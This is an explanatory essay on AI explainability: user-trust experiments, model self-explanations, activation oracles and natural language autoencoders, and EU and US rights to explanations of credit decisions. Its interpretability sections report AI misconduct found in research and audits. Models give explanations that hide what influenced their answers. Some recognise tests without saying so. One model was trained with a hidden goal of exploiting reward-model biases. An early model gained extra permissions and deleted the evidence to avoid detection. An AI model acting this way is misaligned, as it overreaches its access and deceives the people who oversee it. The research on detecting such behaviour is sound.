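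Explanations also failed to protect doctors from a biased model. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Help from a biased model that gave explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. That drop includes the harm from the bad advice itself, so it does not show that the explanations caused it.

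Data scientists tended to trust explanation tools too much, according to Jude's (2020) summary of *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). Researchers interviewed six data scientists about the problems they commonly meet in their work, watched 11 use the tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197. The tools were SHAP, which gives post-hoc explanations, and a generalised additive model, which is readable by design. If Jude's summary is right, having the technical training to understand the numbers doesn't prevent overreliance, and developers can overtrust a readable model as well as a post-hoc explanation.

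### Language models

The systems in these experiments mostly chose from a short list of answers or predicted a number. Language models write explanations in fluent prose, which could make the explanations more persuasive. According to Afroogh and colleagues, studies of language models have found that explanations make people rely more on both correct and incorrect responses. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern with beer reviews and law questions, so it seems to carry over to language models. Afroogh and colleagues do not give the size of the effect, so this evidence can't show whether fluent explanations mislead people more than highlighted words do.

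The maze studies suggest why overreliance would persist. If someone asks a language model a difficult legal question, checking a paragraph of argument may take nearly as much work as answering the question, so many people will just accept the answer. If the model quotes the clause that settles the question, the reader can look it up. This suggests that explanations from language models should reduce overreliance when they point to something a person can quickly verify, but the maze studies did not test language models.

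### What most user studies leave out

Many studies can't support even these limited conclusions. Pičulin and colleagues analysed 607 explainability papers with user studies and found that most lacked a comparison with a baseline, placebo explanations, a discussion of limitations or enough information for others to reproduce them. The participants and tasks also bore little resemblance to real users and applications.

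To separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the suggestion it comes with, a study needs a group that sees the suggestion alone. Even careful experiments can lack this group. Buçinca and colleagues compared explained suggestions with no AI, but no group saw the suggestions without explanations. On cases the AI got wrong, accuracy was 49% without AI and 8% with explained suggestions. The study can't show how much of that drop came from the explanations and how much from the wrong suggestions themselves.

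Liao and Varshney cite a study of a nutrition recommender in which placebo explanations, which look real but contain no useful information, raised trust as much as real explanations did. People were therefore responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

Unrepresentative participants are a problem even when researchers choose a realistic task. Sunny (2025), in *Trust in Transparency*, asked people to submit imaginary loan applications to a system that combined SHAP scores with text written by a language model. The seven participants came from the researcher's neighbourhood and wider circle of friends, and four were students. Sunny fairly describes the study as exploratory, and the participants' comments suggest things to investigate. One complained that an explanation "didn't reflect what the system actually did". But Sunny interviewed them about trust and did not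 measure decisions, and people who need a loan may react differently from people pretending to apply.

Experiments with online workers may also exaggerate how often a professional would accept a bad recommendation. These workers usually earn little for being right, and the maze study showed that people are less likely to overrely on AI when a correct answer is worth more to them. Low pay can't explain all the disappointing results, however, since the fraud analysts were professionals and explanations did not help them.

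A better study for the bank would divide loan officers at random into four groups. All would see the model's score and its confidence. One group would get nothing more, another would get the real explanation, and a third would get a placebo, such as two facts picked at random from the applicant's file. The fourth would get the real explanation only after making their own decisions. Every officer would judge past loans whose outcomes the bank knows, including enough of the model's mistakes to measure how many the officer catches. The study still couldn't cover applicants the bank rejected, because the bank knows the outcomes only of loans it granted.

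Such studies take officers away from their work, so it makes sense to rule out weak explanations first. Chen and Talwalkar propose training a second model on the information a participant would see, including the explanation, and testing whether it can predict the right answer. If the explanation doesn't help this model, it may contain nothing that would help a person. On the fraud data, this test gave the same negative result as the study with analysts. The simulation doesn't imitate human judgement, so it can't predict whether people will use the information well or trust it too much.

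### Replacing explanation with verification

Afroogh and colleagues conclude from evidence like this that researchers should stop trying to win users' trust with post-hoc explanations. They want qualified experts to test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify it if it performs well enough. They compare this to paracetamol, which doctors have prescribed safely for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical tests had shown it was effective. Users could rely on a certified model in the same way, while developers and scientists continued to study its internals.

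The proposal separates trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, a practical dependence on a proven system. It also fits one of Afroogh and colleagues' criticisms of the field, that explanation tools were meant for end users but have mostly helped developers find faults.

The experiments support part of this. Bansal and colleagues found that people and models did better together than either did alone when people saw only a recommendation and a confidence figure, which is information about performance. But confidence figures also need checking, because those from the model that judged the reviews were unreliable until the researchers corrected them. And if data scientists overtrust the tools they use to analyse models, leaving that analysis to developers won't be enough unless someone checks their conclusions.

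The maze studies are a reason not to give up on explanations for users altogether, because they show that people catch more mistakes when they can easily check an explanation. Checking is harder in lending than in medicine. A patient can usually tell whether a painkiller has worked, and a clinical trial follows the people who did not receive the drug. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can check its approvals much more easily than its refusals.

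Verification also describes how a model performs across many cases and can't show why it made a particular decision about one person. The refused applicant's file may list a payment as missed when she made it on time. The model could pass every test and still refuse her, because it would be responding correctly to a false record. If the bank tells her that the missed payment was a reason for the refusal, she can send proof that she paid.

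Afroogh and colleagues recognise that post-hoc explanations are meant to let people contest incorrect decisions as well as to inform their trust, but they object that the explanations are often unfaithful. This is a serious problem for the applicant too, because if the bank wrongly tells her that her debts were the reason, she has no cause to look for the mistake in her payment record.

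## Whether a model's internal workings can be put into words for users

Suppose the bank now uses a language model that reads the applicant's whole file and recommends a decision. The model can also write a reason for its recommendation, and researchers have built tools that turn a language model's activations into English. If the tools' output were accurate, research on internals could help applicants and loan officers directly.

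### Asking the model

Anyone can ask a language model why it recommended refusing a loan. The model has learned many good reasons for refusing loans from human writing, and it can give one of them whether or not that reason affected its recommendation. A fluent explanation is therefore not evidence that the model is accurately describing how it reached the recommendation.

Researchers test a model's explanations of its own answers by adding something to the prompt that influences the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models leaned towards A on the new questions, and their explanations justified the answer without mentioning the pattern.

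Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning could be more reliable than an explanation written afterwards, because the answer can depend on it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to questions, and found that the written reasoning often didn't mention a hint even when it had changed the answer. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning people can learn less from it about what the model is doing.

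Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, which they chose so that the hint changed the model's answer about half the time. When they asked the model whether its answer would change without the hint, it answered yes only 8.6% of the time. If an applicant asked such a model whether her missed payment had made a difference, it would probably answer no, whether or not that was true.

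### Training a model to report on itself

One possible remedy for the problem in the hint experiment is to train a copy of the model on the correct answers, which researchers can find by running the model with and without the hint. Belinda Li and colleagues did this kind of training for three questions: what effect removing a hint has, what effect replacing an activation with one from a different sentence has, and what kind of text produces a given pattern in the activations. For the second question, for example, an activation from "Paris is the capital of" might be replaced with one from "Rome is the capital of".

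The table gives the results for the first two kinds. An answer counted as correct only if it said both whether the output would change and what the new output would be.

| Model answering questions about Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Replacing an activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B without the training | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the training | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B with the training | 83.4% | 64.0% |

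Llama had the same training as Qwen but was worse at predicting Qwen's behaviour. Belinda Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to describe itself better than another model could. Their results on the third kind of question suggest that other models can share this advantage. An earlier version of Llama described the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did, while a much larger Llama model did worse. The advantage seems to depend on how similar the two models' activations are.

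Even a well-trained explainer would add little to the bank's answer about the missed payment. The bank can delete the missed payment from the file and run the model again, which is more reliable than a prediction that is right 83% of the time. A trained explainer would be more convenient, since the applicant could ask it in conversation and would need no special tools. But researchers can train it only on questions they can already answer by experiment, and Belinda Li and colleagues recommend checking its answers by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

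### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study, which they call the target. They run the target on some text and record its activations. They then give the oracle a question with a placeholder in it, such as "? Is this a positive sentiment?", and add the target's activation at the placeholder:

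*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder and *v* is the activation from the target. Dividing *v* by its length and multiplying by the length of *h* makes the two equally strong.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. In some, it answers questions about hidden instructions that the target had received, and in others it classifies the text that the target was reading. In the rest, it predicts the words just before or after the point where the researchers took the activation.

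Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to give clues to a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. They also tested a model that followed instructions hidden in coded text. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time and the best earlier internal method 52%, but a method that used only prompts did better than both. In these tests, the oracle had not been trained on activations from a model with a secret.

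The oracle was still wrong about the secret word in 79% of cases, and its answers gave no sign of this. Karvonen and colleagues note that they did not train it to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when it has little evidence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10%. When they asked one why a model had given its response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about making a brand name memorable. People who have used oracles also complain of answers too vague to be proved wrong.

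Anthropic, several of whose researchers worked on the oracles, says an oracle can also mislead by reporting its own inference as the model's belief. For example, a model's activations may encode several facts about a user without encoding that the user is Irish, and the oracle may draw that conclusion from the facts. Similarly, an oracle could detect a missed payment and high debts in the bank's model and infer that they were the reason for the refusal.

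### Turning an activation into text and back

The question can also suggest an answer to the oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation without being asked a specific question. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and tries to rebuild it, but the compressed version is a passage of English.

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target. Each step of training goes as follows.

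1. The target reads some text, and the researchers record its activation *h* at one point.
2. The first model, the verbaliser, receives *h* and writes a description, *z*.
3. The second model, the reconstructor, receives only *z* and produces an estimate of the activation, *ĥ*.
4. The researchers compute the squared error, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². They adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser favour descriptions that lead to small errors.

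They report the results as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. An FVE of 1 would mean a perfect reconstruction.

The squared error does not require *z* to be readable, and in some early experiments *z* became garbled even as the FVE rose. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model reading each passage would be thinking about. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. The FVE was 0.3 to 0.4 after the preliminary training and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training. The descriptions kept the style of the summaries, and Fraser-Taliente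 and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions probably inherited unknown biases too.

The remaining 0.2 to 0.4 is the share of the variation between activations that the reconstructor cannot recover from the description, not the share of the description's sentences that are false. The measure weights differences by size, not importance, so the missing part could be noise or could include the one fact that decided a loan. The recovered part isn't all insight into the model either, because some descriptions quote the text that the target was reading.

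### A reply in Russian

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, in one case Russian. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the prompt's one obvious cue, the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

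The researchers found the same pattern in four other conversations, in which the model had switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the descriptions mentioned the right language long before the switch and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. This led the researchers to suspect that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

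This is the strongest case for NLAs because the training data independently confirmed the hypothesis. It also shows an advantage over oracles, since nobody would have thought to ask whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker.

Another check is to change a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, this time with Opus 4.6. In the description of the activation at the line break, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other to get a direction Δ, and added it to the model's activation:

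*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending its line with "rabbit", but the intervention succeeded only about 50% of the time. Some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Even the successes might only show that adding "mouse" to an activation makes the model write "mouse".

A second experiment avoided that problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the resulting direction, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Because the edit did not mention odd numbers, this is better evidence that the descriptions had captured something the model was using. But the model's preference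 for even numbers depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version.

### Looking for hidden motives

Anthropic mainly uses NLAs to check, before releasing a model, whether it has recognised a test without mentioning it. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions showed signs that Claude had recognised the test in 16% of cases when it was tested for destructive behaviour while coding, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% in real conversations.

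Nobody can directly verify whether a model "really" believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It generally fell when they made test prompts more realistic. It rose when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and fell when they weakened it. They conclude that the measure can be used to compare tests, but that a figure of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time.

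They also ran an auditing test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden aim was to exploit biases in reward models, the same aim as in the model that Lindsey and colleagues examined. Its training had included synthetic documents about a made-up research paper on these biases. The model added chocolate to recipes, for example, because it had learned that reward models scored this highly. An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the hidden aim. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with other tools.

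The NLA made a large relative difference, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents about the made-up paper, it did well by searching, and adding the NLA didn't help. When it could search all the training data, it mostly looked in the later stages, which didn't contain those documents, and the NLA helped. The NLA seems most useful when an auditor doesn't have the relevant training data or doesn't know where to look in it.

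### False details

NLA descriptions also contain many false statements. One description of the couplet's activation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another wrongly described a passage on Korean history as mentioning a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a passage's general theme were true more often than statements about details, and that statements that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring activations were more likely to be true. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and confirm anything important by another method.

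These checks work for claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the original text. There is no such text for checking a claim about the model's reasoning, such as "the model doubts the applicant's income". If the bank's NLA wrongly reported a second missed payment, the loan officer could find the mistake by checking the file, but she could not tell whether the reported doubt was also false.

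Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported details increased on three families of open models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting the models' behaviour. They propose basing the training signal on distributions of possible activations instead of a single one, which limited the increase.

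Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had another language model reward verifiably true claims in the descriptions and penalise verifiably false ones. Doing this only for a short period at the end of training made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague and full of hedges. A description can avoid false statements by saying very little, so users would need to know how informative it is as well as how often it is wrong.

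### What the reconstruction test rewards

The underlying problem may be the reconstruction test itself. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. A library's shelf mark lets a librarian find a book without describing its contents. A sentence could identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does in the model.

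*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests how much individual claims matter to the reconstruction. It uses descriptions from a publicly released NLA for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B and replaces one specific claim at a time with a false alternative. Only about 2% of the 1,517 replacements noticeably affected the reconstruction. Paraphrasing a whole description did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction. The verbaliser's score therefore seems to depend on the general gist, and a false detail barely lowers it.

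The 2% is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a check, it detected only 28% of the topics that Dingeto knew were in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims in their larger NLA worsened reconstruction more, on average, than removing false ones. But the pattern was too noisy to judge single claims, as a loan officer would need to do.

Dingeto found that the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes in small models trained on artificial stories and market scenes, where he knew every fact. For example, a verbaliser might always write "red" for blue objects, and the reconstructor would learn to treat "red" as blue. The reconstruction would then be good even though the description was false. When he replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the false wording lost most of its effect on the reconstruction, while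 true claims kept theirs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they found little evidence of codes. Their test can detect a code that depends on word choice or order, but it could miss a code made of false claims, because the altered descriptions still make the same claims. Nobody has shown that large NLAs develop such codes, and a separately trained reconstructor would be a good way to test for them.

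Dingeto proposes training the target model so that a simple probe can read chosen facts from its activations. People can then check the description against the probe. In a small pretrained model, the probe gave true claims higher scores than false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without this training. A bank could in principle choose the facts that are important under the law or its own policy, but it would have to train the lending model itself. The probe also covers only facts chosen in advance.

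### Whose knowledge the words contain

Even a true description may reveal nothing about the model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, point out that a true statement can come from three places. It may repeat the input, which the researcher already has. It may come from the general knowledge of the model that writes the description. Only if it comes from the target's own internal state, and couldn't be found from outside, does it contain what they call privileged information. (This Li is Millicent Li, and the Li who trained models to explain themselves is Belinda.)

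Millicent Li and colleagues studied two earlier methods of putting activations into words, one of which trains the verbaliser on questions and answers, much as Karvonen and colleagues do. They used an existing test with questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama-3.1-8B as both target and verbaliser, the trained method answered 64% of the questions correctly. The same model also scored 64% when it read the input text and the question without any activations. A second model, Ministral, scored 68% from the text alone and 61% with the trained method.

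They then trained a model to rebuild the input text from the activations, and asked another model to answer the questions from the rebuilt text. This worked about as well as the trained verbaliser on most of the tasks. A verbaliser could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers invented people with favourite foods, sports and other attributes, and trained only the target model on these facts. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the people's names, the trained verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts so that names no longer predicted them. With invented names and attributes, its accuracy was 0%.

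In the reverse experiment, the researchers taught the invented facts to the verbaliser but not to the target. A faithful verbaliser should have got every question wrong, because the target's activations couldn't contain the answers. The trained verbaliser answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute, so it was reporting facts from its own training as if they came from the target.

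Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled facts, using oracles with broader training. On open models, the oracles were correct about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a model without that training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they were correct 35% of the time. The oracles had never learned these facts, so at least some of the answers must have come from the activations. This counters the claim that such tools can only repeat the input or their own knowledge, but the oracles were still wrong about most of the facts.

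Four controls would help to settle where a description comes from. The 2025 and 2026 studies used some of them.

| Control | What it tests | Who has used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give a model the input text without activations | Whether the text alone would be enough | Millicent Li and colleagues; Bazzani and Mossing |
| Ask about facts that only the target has learned | Whether the tool can read the target's knowledge | Millicent Li and colleagues; Karvonen and colleagues |
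| Ask about facts that only the describing model has learned | Whether it substitutes its own knowledge | Millicent Li and colleagues |
| Change the target's activations directly | Whether the description changes to match | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues; Bazzani and Mossing |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full input would probably do well on the tests they used to track the NLA's progress. The results of their auditing contest are harder to explain by the input, because the NLA sometimes named the made-up study even on general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?" But they had built the NLA from the model with the hidden aim, so the verbaliser had also learned about that study. This may not matter to an auditor, who wants to find out what the model has learned by any means, but it matters to anyone who wants to know why the model gave a particular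 answer, since the verbaliser's output may include knowledge that played no part in that answer.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether Qwen3-8B could judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author more accurately from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the document itself. It did so for almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question. The descriptions therefore contained information missing from the model's direct answers. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the documents alone, so the clues were in the text, and the verbaliser may have learned to make the inference itself.

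Their other main test is closer to what the applicant wants to know. When Qwen3-8B got a question wrong after seeing a misleading hint, a judge used the NLA description to decide whether the hint had caused the error. Performance improved early in training and then levelled off, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input. They also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

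This is a serious limitation for an applicant who wants to know whether she would have got the loan without the missed payment. Belinda Li and colleagues got good predictions about hints, but they trained their model on the results of that same experiment. A general description of an activation seems a poor substitute for changing the input and running the model again.

### Who uses these tools

So far the users have been researchers. Anthropic has used NLAs in its pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. In one investigation, an early version of Mythos Preview had found a way to gain extra permissions on a computer system and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Anthropic has also released its code, several trained NLAs for open models and a public online demonstration, and researchers elsewhere have used these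 to test its claims.

The amount of computation needed is one obstacle to wider use. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every point in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing try to reduce the computation by averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average. This helps with things that persist over a long passage. In one test, a model with a broken tool invented the information it had been asked to look up. Descriptions of averaged activations were more likely to reveal this, as long as the average didn't extend beyond the invented passage. But something present at only one point, such as a secret word, gets lost in the average.

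A warning that a chatbot has just invented a fact would be useful to almost anyone, but none of the main studies of oracles and NLAs reports a test with lay users. Researchers have instead scored the tools on benchmarks, often with another language model as the judge, and in contests between AI agents. The experiments on overreliance give good reason to test the descriptions with lay users before showing them to a loan officer. An NLA describes the model's supposed thoughts in confident English but gets many details wrong, and it gives her no way to check the claims about the model's reasoning.

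A more realistic use for now is for the bank's developers to read the descriptions and test what they find. If the word "postcode" keeps appearing in descriptions of refused files, they can change the postcodes, rerun the model and count how many recommendations differ. The bank could then give the applicant the result of that test instead of the NLA's text.

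## What people affected by automated decisions still lack

Whether a test result like this is enough for the refused applicant depends partly on her legal rights. In 2025, the European Union's highest court addressed those rights in a case that also began with a credit check.

### A refusal over €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet instead sent CK a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The score suggested that her credit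 standing was very good, although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so CK went to court again. The Viennese court asked an expert what the firm should have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The firm would also have had to list scores it had produced with the same rule over a year, so that CK could check all this.

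The Viennese court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires. It held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The main purpose of this right is to let people contest a decision, which they can't do properly unless they understand the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A diagram of the circuits inside a neural network would presumably fail for the same reason.

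According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), CK must be able to understand which of her data the firm used and how it used them. The court said it could be appropriate to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different, but it did not require this. Such an explanation would be close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

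Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets allowed it to withhold further information, and Austrian law generally supported that position. The Court of Justice ruled that national law can't make it a general rule to deny access when a trade secret is involved. A firm that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

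The ruling makes faithfulness a legal matter as well as a scientific one, because a plausible reason that played no part in the score is not part of the procedure "actually applied". But CK would find it hard to detect such a reason by herself. She had grounds for suspicion because her very good score contradicted the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a false explanation that fitted the refusal, she would not have had that clue.

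### Decisions that a person signs

The GDPR's right to contest covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. This could exclude the bank's applicant, because a loan officer signs the refusal. An earlier Court of Justice ruling, SCHUFA (2023), closed part of this gap. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. The ruling covers a phone company that buys scores from a specialist firm, but it is less clear that it covers a bank that scores its own applicants and whose officers sometimes overrule the model.

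The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, includes a right that fits this bank better. Under the current text, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives her this right, so it adds most in cases the GDPR doesn't cover.

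When people can start using it is less clear. According to the National Law Review, Annex III of the Act lists credit assessment as a high-risk use. The rules for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. Under the amended timetable, which Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 113*, the rules on classifying high-risk systems and the main duties of their developers and users apply from 2 December 2027. The date for high-risk systems built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, but Article 86 doesn't cover those products.

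The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act, so the right has formally applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply yet.

Another clause supports the later date. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect only if their design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this means no private bank's existing lending model could come under Article 86 before December 2027, and a model the bank doesn't significantly change could stay outside it for years afterwards. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This is the most natural reading of the two clauses together, but a court could disagree.

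People also need to know that a system was used in a decision before they can ask about it. The AI Act will require organisations to tell them, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists this duty among the postponed rules that have a grace period.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, including the principal ones, whatever technology they used to make the decision. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The rule's official interpretation suggests that lenders normally give no more than four reasons. Many lenders take them from standard lists, with entries such as "balances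 on bankcard or revolving accounts too high compared to credit limits".

Regulators have also published guidance on how this duty applies to complex algorithms. A new administration can withdraw that guidance quickly, but the duty to give specific reasons would remain because it comes from the regulation.

| Source of the right | When it applies | What the applicant can obtain | Position in October 2026 |
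| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Software alone decides, with serious effects for her | Which of her data the lender used, and how | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The lender bases its decision on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably little practical effect on private lenders before December 2027 |
| Regulation B | A lender refuses her credit | The specific principal reasons | In force |

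None of the three requires a particular explanation method. A lender can use SHAP, a counterfactual search or a readable model, as long as the resulting explanation meets the standard.

### Two explanations of the same refusal

In the loan model from earlier, the applicant's high debts and missed payment put her risk at 0.80, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.60. Suppose the bank uses one of the usual methods to explain its decision and sends her Shapley values of 0.30 for debt and 0.20 for the missed payment.

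These numbers correctly divide the gap between her risk and the 0.30 risk of someone with low debts and no missed payment. But she can't learn from them that the bank would have approved her with only one of the two problems. She could even get the wrong answer by adding the 0.30 for debt to the starting risk of 0.30, which gives 0.60, while the model's estimate for someone with high debts alone is 0.50. The names of the factors are easy to understand, but the numbers mean little to someone who doesn't know which reference person they are measured against.

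The list helps her contest the decision if it includes the right items. If the missed payment is a clerical error, seeing it on the list lets her challenge the record. But if the reference person had also missed a payment, her missed payment would have scored 0, and she would have had no reason to check that entry.

The bank could probably satisfy Regulation B by dropping the numbers and naming high debts and the missed payment as its reasons. That would not be enough under the GDPR, because the list shows which data mattered but not how the model combined them. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting was much like a list of attributions with equal scores, and the Austrian court found it insufficient.

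Suppose the bank instead writes, "With low debts, we would have approved you." This is true of the model, and she can understand it without technical knowledge. But it doesn't mention the missed payment, so it wouldn't help her find the clerical error. It is also too narrow for the GDPR standard because it covers only one item of data.

A second counterfactual, about the missed payment, solves both problems here. She can see from the two counterfactuals that the combination of factors led to the refusal. But with hundreds of inputs, the bank could still choose which true counterfactuals to mention, so an applicant who suspects discrimination would need to ask about a counterfactual of her own.

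Some of the most useful information for contesting a decision comes from the bank's data records, and neither method produces it. If the bank told her that the missed payment was due in March and which credit agency had reported it, she could check the record and know whom to ask for a correction. More research on attribution or model internals would not supply these details.

She also can't check anything the bank tells her about its model. A supervisory authority could, without understanding the weights, by running the real model on her file and changing one entry at a time. For individual refusals, giving an independent body this access would probably help more than a better explanation method. It would be less useful for describing the principles a large neural network follows in general, because a few reruns show only what happens to one file. Research on internals could help there if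 it produced short descriptions that the authority could test.

### Changes she can actually make

Many refused applicants care less about contesting the decision than about getting a different one next time. Researchers use "recourse" to mean a person's ability to reverse a decision by changing things within her control. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different decision, offers recourse only if she can make that change. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) for the point that an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model and still be useless if it requires someone to change her age or race.

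In the loan example, the smallest change might be to remove the missed payment. If the record is correct, she can't do that. Recourse methods therefore restrict the search to possible actions:

minimise cost(*a*) over all *a* in *A*(*x*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) ≤ 0.60

Here *x* is her file, *a* is a set of changes to it, and *f* is the predicted risk. *A*(*x*) contains only changes that someone in her position could make. It can exclude any change to race, allow age only to increase, and let her gain a degree but not lose one. The cost measures how hard each change would be for her.

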